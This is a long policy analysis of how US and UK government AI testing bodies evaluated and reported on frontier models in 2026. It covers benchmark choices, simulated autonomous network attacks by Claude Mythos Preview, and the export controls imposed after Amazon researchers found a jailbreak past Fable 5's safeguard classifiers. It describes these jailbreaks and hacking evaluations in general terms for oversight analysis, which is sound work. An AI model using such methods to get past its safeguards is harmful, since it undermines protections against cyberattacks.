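There is a good reason to keep some tests private. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with the centre, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on familiar questions without becoming more capable. Scale has a commercial interest in selling private tests, but overfitting is a real problem, and V4's results are consistent with it. V4 was nearly level with GPT-5.5 on well-known mathematics tests but far behind on PortBench.

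The eight-month figure depends heavily on which tests CAISI chose. V4 fell well short on PortBench, a test of abstract reasoning and a set of hacking challenges, none of which had appeared in the table for Kimi K2 Thinking five months earlier. CAISI says it chose its tests before it saw the results, which is good practice, but it points to no dated public record of that choice. It also partly estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the challenges. CAISI changed the suite again for GLM-5.2. It had reason to replace tests that models were close to mastering, but changing tests can make a trend line less reliable.

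Some of the security gap that the first DeepSeek report found between DeepSeek and the American models may come from how the models were distributed. A company that runs its own model can add filters, whereas a user who downloads one gets only the refusals that the developer trained into it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, was the natural control, but NIST's summary gave no separate security result for it. The summary also gave a fourfold ratio for Communist Party narratives without the underlying rates, so even the higher rate may be low.

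Some of NIST's wording doesn't fit its figures well. It called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The models tied on one of the two cyber tests, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and DeepSeek 36.7. NIST also gave GLM-5.2's score on the Chrome test as 21.4 per cent in its report on that model and 24 per cent in its report on Kimi K3 two weeks later, without explaining the difference. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking. Readers can spot them only because CAISI published the numbers, and they can't do the same with its private reports on American models.

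Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that testers have tended to check only an agent's final answer and so miss serious mistakes along the way. This criticism applies to many of CAISI's benchmarks, which count the share of tasks solved. The tests on Kimi K3 partly avoid the problem because they record how far the model got through each attack. But they measure success at attacking, so they would not detect damage a model caused while doing an ordinary office job.

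### Is CAISI partisan?

Critics accuse CAISI of staying neutral about American models while taking sides against Chinese ones. Its defenders reply that it needs no confidentiality agreement to test an open-weight model, that the Chinese models are already public, and that anyone can check the data.

The lack of an agreement with the Chinese developers explains much of the difference in treatment. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so it owed the developers nothing and had no access to lose. AISI's conduct supports this explanation. In its trends report of December 2025, AISI refused to compare specific developers' models. Seven months later it put its name to a report that ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 but gave the leading American models' results without naming them. British ministers had no obvious wish to promote American AI, but AISI depended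 on American companies for access.

The argument that the Chinese models were already public is less convincing, because it would also justify publishing full reports on American models after launch, as the two institutes did in 2024. Kimi K3 was also only partly public. Moonshot AI was already offering it as a service when the report came out, but did not plan to release the weights until 27 July, four days later. A government or customer could have used the findings to ask Moonshot AI to wait. No American developer faced a published CAISI evaluation of this kind just before an irreversible release.

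CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 also shows that confidentiality does not rule out publishing American models' scores. It included results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations. Mythos Preview was far better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, scoring 57.2 per cent on the Chrome test against GLM-5.2's 21.4 per cent. But the report was about the risks of the Chinese model, and CAISI examined GLM-5.2's safeguards at length without assessing Mythos Preview separately.

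The timing makes the imbalance harder to defend. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's new executive order on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. They reportedly worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause came in the same month as a temporary ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called chaotic.

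Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. His letter, which his office released as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. He said that its work on DeepSeek helped businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". CAISI had reported security flaws and possible risks, so Budd went further than its findings when he called the platforms unsafe.

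The two reports that followed in July were about Chinese models. Either officials had lifted the pause within weeks or they had never meant it to cover China. Neither report had a section on censorship. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why, and complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on Chinese models' propaganda (Khanna, 2026). Both politicians wanted more published, and both argued for it largely in terms of China.

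This evidence supports the charge as it applies to what CAISI publishes and how Lutnick presents it, but the charge is much weaker as a criticism of the measurements. CAISI reported that V4 was good value, that GLM-5.2 was hard to hijack and that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 at some mathematics, and none of these findings helped the case for American dominance. A reader can reasonably trust most of the scores and still object that only one country's models get this kind of public scrutiny.

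### A small budget and no permanent director

The Associated Press (AP) reported in November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. That would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. AP described the centre as "tiny" and said that staff had left. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, although a stronger centre could test OpenAI's own models more closely.

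CAISI's leadership has been even less secure than its funding. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took charge in April 2026 and held the post for only four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, but this has not been established. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. In the autumn the centre took its third name in three years, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

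The centre still publishes guidance on methods, so the Associated Press's report that it had stopped publishing research needs some qualification. It joined the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents break out of their limits during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says these drew on the centre's experience of testing frontier models. On 24 November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Other evaluators can use this advice, but it gives the public no findings about any particular American model.

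Partners can also publish results that the centre does not. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, and announced results from about 30 frontier models. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as one that could serve a harmful purpose. This arrangement saves public money, but it lets the company decide how to present the results.

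AISI's larger budget lets it do work that CAISI would struggle to afford, such as the research behind AISI's trends report. A lack of money may also explain why some of CAISI's reports are short web pages covering only a few tests. But a small budget is a poor explanation for the lack of reports on American models, because CAISI has already paid to test them and publishing a table of scores would cost little more. Publishing the scores might, however, lose CAISI a developer's cooperation or the White House's goodwill, and a centre with an acting director is badly placed to risk either.

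## Claude Mythos Preview: public findings on a model its developer held back

In April 2026 AISI published detailed findings on Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. CAISI has mostly avoided publishing such findings on named American models. Anthropic had decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the public, largely because it was so good at hacking. AISI confirmed part of what Anthropic had claimed about the model, but gave no opinion on whether the company was right to hold it back.

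### From announcement to advice

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report released with the model, states that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced that it would give the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers used them. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these organisations would get up to $100 million of free use, and the model would not go on general sale.

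Anthropic wrote that its safety policy had not required it to restrict the model. It had been discussing the model's hacking ability with American officials, though it did not say whether they had asked for anything.

AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The New York Times. It is not entirely clear when that access began. AISI later called its April work "pre-deployment testing", and Anthropic said only that "government organizations" had been among its outside testers. But Anthropic's 7 April report included results from an unnamed tester that closely match AISI's, including the first completion of a simulated network attack and a failure on a simulated industrial one. AISI was probably that tester. If so, the public first read AISI's main findings in Anthropic's report.

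AISI published its own account on 13 April. Two days later, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) asked British business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief executive made a similar appeal in the Financial Times (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). The following week the UK government announced that Jarvis would ask leading AI companies to help it build AI-powered defences.

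In early March, ministers were still refusing to tell MPs whether AISI had assessed Grok. Openness was easier with Mythos Preview because Anthropic had already announced the model and described it as dangerous. AISI's findings therefore revealed no secret product and supported the company's account. Publishing a finding that the model was unremarkable would have tested AISI's independence more.

### The simulated attack

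The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) main test, called The Last Ones, was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI later gave Kimi K3 a similar test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

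AISI also used shorter puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert level, a level no model had reached before 2025. AISI called this "continued improvement" and reserved "significant improvement" for the long attacks.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, the same limited conclusion it later drew about Kimi K3. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI could not "say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

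Some of the caveats suggest that the result understates the model's ability. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the equipment.

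On 13 May the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI warned that its estimates can change considerably with later versions of a model, even without a new release. It did not say which version Anthropic's partners were using, so readers could not tell which result applied to the model already in use.

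### What ten attempts can support

As with the invented model Larch, ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate. The table shows exact 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the true success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely. The calculation assumes that the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

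| Model | Completed The Last Ones | Exact 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65 per cent |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88 per cent |

The April result shows that the model can complete the attack, since one success is enough to show that, but it is a poor guide to how often the model would succeed. The apparent doubling by May could also be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Even a gap at least as large as that between the model's three completions and Opus 4.6's none would occur about 21 per cent of the time if those two models were equally good.

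The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6, because it also counts progress in the attempts that failed. Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model "appears to have gained new capabilities" by May. The best support is that it completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, though AISI did not say how often the first version had tried it.

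This uncertainty matters less to a company with weak defences, where an attacker might make many attempts unnoticed. If the true success rate were 7 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 30 per cent, the chance would be 97 per cent. A well-monitored network might catch the attacker on the first attempt, which is why AISI's plan to build simulations with active defenders was important.

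### Silence on the restriction

In April, AISI did not mention that Anthropic had restricted the model or say whether it should have. Its closest comment on the restriction came in May, when it wrote that access to "today's controlled capabilities may diffuse over time". This suggests that the restriction might not keep such abilities scarce for long, which could be a reason either to hold the model back to gain time or to release it to more defenders.

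AISI also left out much of what a verdict would need. It did not discuss the model's safeguards, the choice of partners or how long the restriction should last. Its two posts covered only hacking and related software skills, although Anthropic had also invited outside groups to test for risks from weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that it had taken the outside results into account in its risk assessment, so AISI may have influenced the decision, but neither organisation has explained how.

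One reasonable defence of AISI's silence is that the institute could hardly have judged a general release whose safeguards did not exist. Anthropic monitored its partners for misuse but did not block their requests, because it trusted them and they needed the model's full abilities. A general release would have required much stronger filters, and Anthropic later wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them.

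AISI stayed neutral about the release but gave public advice to possible victims of an attack. It told organisations to install security updates, control access and keep comprehensive logs, and warned that more models with these abilities were likely.

AISI's silence on the release decision did the public little harm in this case because Anthropic had already chosen the cautious option. If the company had put Mythos Preview on general sale on 7 April, AISI could have published the same findings and advice, almost word for word, and the public would have had no official view on a launch that the developer itself thought too dangerous.

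### How others used the findings

AISI had set no danger threshold, so readers had to decide how alarming "3 of 10" was. AISI called the model "a step up" from earlier ones. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that it was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed. Six days later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI had found it "incrementally more capable" (Black, 2026, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*). Black still called the change a clear escalation and wanted the operators to take much the same precautions.

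The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. AISI had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In May it was more cautious than the ministers, saying that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had beaten that trend but that it did not know whether they marked a new one.

Neither letter defended or criticised the restriction, but the law firm CMS used AISI's evaluation in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* to argue that it would be "naïve and dangerous" to dismiss Anthropic's warnings. The software developer Simon Willison had accepted the restriction without relying on AISI's evaluation, calling extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" on the day of the announcement.

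Security companies could use the findings to warn defenders. Airbus Protect (2026) called AISI's report "a warning disguised as a milestone" and described the evaluation as a rigorous test against "real-world cyber capabilities", although the attacks were simulated. The journalist Tom Quinn drew almost the opposite lesson, writing that the jury was "still out" on Anthropic's claims because AISI could not say whether the model threatened well-defended systems. His article also presented the model as strong on isolated tasks and weaker on long attacks, although AISI had seen the greatest advance in long attacks.

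### Was the restriction marketing?

On 14 April, the day after AISI published, the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall told MPs that "they cry wolf all the time". In the Business and Trade Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), she compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's claim in 2019 that an early GPT model was too dangerous to release. She accepted that Anthropic was partly being careful, but saw "a huge element of hype" meant to persuade customers that they would have to buy the product. She also called AISI the best institute of its kind in the world but didn't mention its new findings, which she may not have seen, having flown in from America the night before.

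Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos Preview as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*.

AISI's findings are good evidence that Anthropic did not make up the model's hacking ability. AISI, a public body with nothing to sell, designed its own test, and Mythos Preview did something that no earlier model had managed. But AISI did not test Anthropic's most alarming claim, that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

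The evidence for that claim came mostly from Anthropic. It published details of some flaws that had since been fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Once Anthropic reveals those details, outsiders can recompute the code to check that the company had them in April.

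The argument about rival models held up better. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* describes how, within weeks, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that result is indistinguishable from Mythos Preview's three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes sceptics' further argument that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. This makes the restriction look less necessary, but a short period without a disaster does not show that either model is harmless.

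Hacking tests cannot show why Anthropic restricted the model. The decision could have been both prudent and good for business, and partners would have to pay for the model once their free use ran out. Stephenson Harwood observed that judging Anthropic's motives was not AISI's task. AISI still gave the company useful publicity, because any customer could now read a government laboratory's confirmation that Mythos Preview outperformed its predecessors. AISI could have avoided this only by withholding the findings, which would have left defenders to rely on the company's word.

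### Governments without access

Most governments could not check either Anthropic's claims or AISI's findings. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said in April that her staff had not tested the model, although talks with its developers had given them "meaningful insight" into how it worked. The EU's AI Office had also talked to Anthropic without getting access, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Lucilla Sioli, an official at the office, still said that "in our analysis of the model" it had significant capabilities, but that analysis must have relied largely on what others had reported.

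The EU still had no access to the model on 12 May, when Schaefer (2026) warned in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that this could leave Europe exposed to AI-powered attacks. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to get the model. But ENISA was still negotiating the conditions, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA began testing only around September, by which time the model was Mythos 5.

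American agencies had access to Mythos Preview, but CAISI did not publish its scores for the model until July, in its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. AISI was therefore the main public source of government test results on Mythos Preview for the first three months. It could test the model only because Anthropic chose to give it access, and that autumn the company reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it.

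## The US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreigner access to them without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. The controls lasted 18 days. In April, Anthropic had made a similar decision itself when it chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the new models' safeguards, but the best-known account of its conclusions is a single sentence from Anthropic.

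### An executive order, then a launch

President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on 2 June. Anthropic wrote at the end of the month that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the policy, which puts the start of planning in late April. According to *AISN #75*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, the order asked developers for voluntary early access and divided testing among several security bodies, including the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, rather than giving CAISI the central role. Days after the order, CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its evaluations.

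On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they detected one about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had no such block on hacking and went only to the partners in Project Glasswing, who already had access to Mythos Preview.

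Outside testers had tried to defeat Fable 5's classifiers before the launch. Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public bounty scheme had produced no "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic also said that Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The public had again learned of a government evaluator's significant finding from the developer. Three days later, Anthropic named AISI among the testers who had not found a universal jailbreak, without mentioning its progress towards one.

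Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government had accepted the launch. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials complained Anthropic had released the model before the government set up the clearinghouse planned in Trump's order. Anthropic describes that body as a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which would be an odd place to seek approval for a model. Since the order created no formal approval, Anthropic may have taken a lack of objections as consent that officials did not believe they had given.

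### The order of 12 June

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells its models, was the source of the finding that alarmed the White House. Its researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company told senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model. Amazon said only that governments often consult it about security risks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asked why Amazon would harm a business in which it had invested so much.

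Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down without giving details of the problem, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously enough the request to fix the faults. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Almost all these people spoke anonymously, and each side had an interest in making the other look unreasonable.

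Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence to export either model to any country or to make it available to any foreigner, "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the licence requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

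Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use them, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality. It had received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Officials had intended the full shutdown, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He also quotes press reports that Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and that Washington refused.

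Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The law fit the case poorly because Anthropic's models stay on its own or its partners' servers and customers use them over the internet. Other experts said the export rules do not control this kind of use. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that access to a capability crosses the border, but the weights never leave the United States. He adds that models with published weights have so far faced no export restrictions. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question open.

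Reuters and Bloomberg both saw Lutnick's letter. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger that the law recognises but offered no evidence that these models posed it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

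### How serious was the jailbreak?

According to Anthropic, the researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The company said the flaws were minor and already known. It then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

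FOX Business gave a far more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's side had more support from outside experts. The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared towards offensive purposes. More than 80 security specialists, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls, and the number later passed 100. Most of them had presumably not seen Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about what rival models could do than about the jailbreak.

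Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said that Amazon's method had got past them only within that margin. This does not rule out the possibility that a method that works on easy flaws could also work on hard ones. The Center for AI Safety noted that Anthropic thought the unrestricted model too dangerous for general release, so a Fable 5 with easily bypassed safeguards could pose much the same danger.

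Mowshowitz, who thought the order absurd, proposed an experiment that could settle the matter. Testers would attack real, unrepaired software containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, some would use Fable 5 with the disputed jailbreak and others would use Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. CAISI already compares models on hacking tasks and was well placed to run the test. Publishing the result would have done much to justify or discredit the order.

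### The terms of return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers took part and that the talks ended without agreement. Sean Cairncross, reportedly one of the officials who had told CAISI to pause its public reports, also joined the meeting.

The government restored access in stages:

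| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on a list approved by the government |
| From 1 July | The general public, worldwide | A set of American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick's complaint had been about a way round Fable 5's safeguards, yet Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first. This order makes sense if the government cared most about who the users were. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of these partners and allowed their foreign employees, and Anthropic's, to use the model too. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove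 and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy him.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick announced on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" was striking because four weeks earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory preclearance.

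The most detailed account of the terms is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for government research and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. But Anthropic described its promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell which ones the government demanded.

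The 99 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said any answers that got through would lack the detail an attacker needs, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. A government test could have checked both points.

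Lutnick's original letter was about foreign military intelligence, a danger the new classifier does not obviously address, yet Fable 5 went back on sale around the world. Perhaps officials concluded that better filters made the model useless to foreign spies. They may also have had private assurances about foreign users, since Axios reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed on that point. According to Semafor, officials had suspected that a group linked to China was already using the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company and that it blocks access from China.

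Anthropic also proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily others could find it. This would give governments a clearer basis for deciding when to act. But Anthropic had just argued that Amazon's method gave users nothing beyond existing tools, so by Anthropic's account the method would score low on the first measure of the scale it was proposing.

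The restrictions also affected OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, even without an order. On 26 June OpenAI said that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, because the administration had asked it to. The think tank CEPA argued that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. That seems about right as a description of how companies would now treat a request from the White House, but it overstates the law, since no statute required OpenAI to agree.

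### What CAISI found, and who reported it

Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The attribution is surprising because CAISI does not give release verdicts. The statement also falls well short of a finding, since it includes no scores, methods or dates and comes from the company whose product was being tested. Lutnick's letters, as the press described and quoted them, did not cite a CAISI finding.

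The missing date matters because Congress would want it before deciding whether CAISI needed more staff, more authority or better access to the commerce secretary. If CAISI reached this opinion before 12 June, the secretary acted against the judgement of his own department's testers, perhaps for good reasons that they did not know about. If CAISI tested the old safeguards only afterwards, the government restricted the models based on a private company's report and consulted its own specialists later. Officials may overrule scientists, and in an emergency they may have to act before the scientists have finished.

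Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government treated Anthropic as it would any other company. Anthropic said that the same standard would halt nearly every new release in the industry. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute does not show that the order was retaliation, but the obvious way to address the suspicion would have been to publish a threshold, with results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 side by side.

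### Separate roles in one department

There is a case for having CAISI test the models and Secretary Lutnick make the decision, as the government did. CAISI did not have to say publicly that a developer's product should come off the market, which could have made companies less willing to cooperate voluntarily. The decision also involved political questions, such as how much risk from foreign intelligence services to accept and how much harm to do to American customers, and Lutnick answers to the president and Congress for such choices.

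The separation was weak, though, because CAISI belongs to Lutnick's department, its researchers sat in on the negotiations, and its testing supported the company's case for getting its models back. A developer could reasonably conclude that what CAISI learned in a voluntary test might be used in an export order. CAISI's silence did not keep it out of the argument either, because Anthropic was free to quote its opinion. CAISI would have looked more neutral if it had published its results and let others characterize them.

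The secrecy harmed the public more than it helped CAISI. The government had taken a product away from hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, and interrupted the work of about 200 organisations that had been using Mythos to look for flaws. When it restored access, Lutnick did not say publicly what had changed. Some secrecy was justified, since publishing a working jailbreak would have helped attackers. But the department could have said how serious it thought the jailbreak was, whether rival models could do the same things and what Anthropic had to fix, without requiring CAISI to give a verdict.

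Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. Later US measures have only partly provided this. By 10 September officials had still not published the framework for voluntary testing. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord of 29 September may reveal more about the six companies' safeguards, but they cannot make the government explain an order like Lutnick's. The bill introduced in Congress in November would give the government clear legal powers, but the NSA would carry out the reviews, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish its reasons unless the law requires it to.

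## Mythos 5.1 and the dispute over British access, September and October 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without first giving it to AISI. In April AISI had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. In the six weeks after the September release, newspapers reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers, and a British minister then announced that AISI would be able to test them after all. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officials in Washington and London.

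### A launch without British testers

Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. It announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

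The Financial Times reported about a week later that AISI had not received the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed the stronger claim that no company had ever withheld a major model from AISI before launch. Outsiders could not check that claim because the government had refused in January to say which models AISI could see.

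Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the Financial Times story, cites a government source who said that British national security officials feared AISI would stop getting the most advanced models. According to the article, some officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold this model, but they had no confirmation. The Financial Times had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

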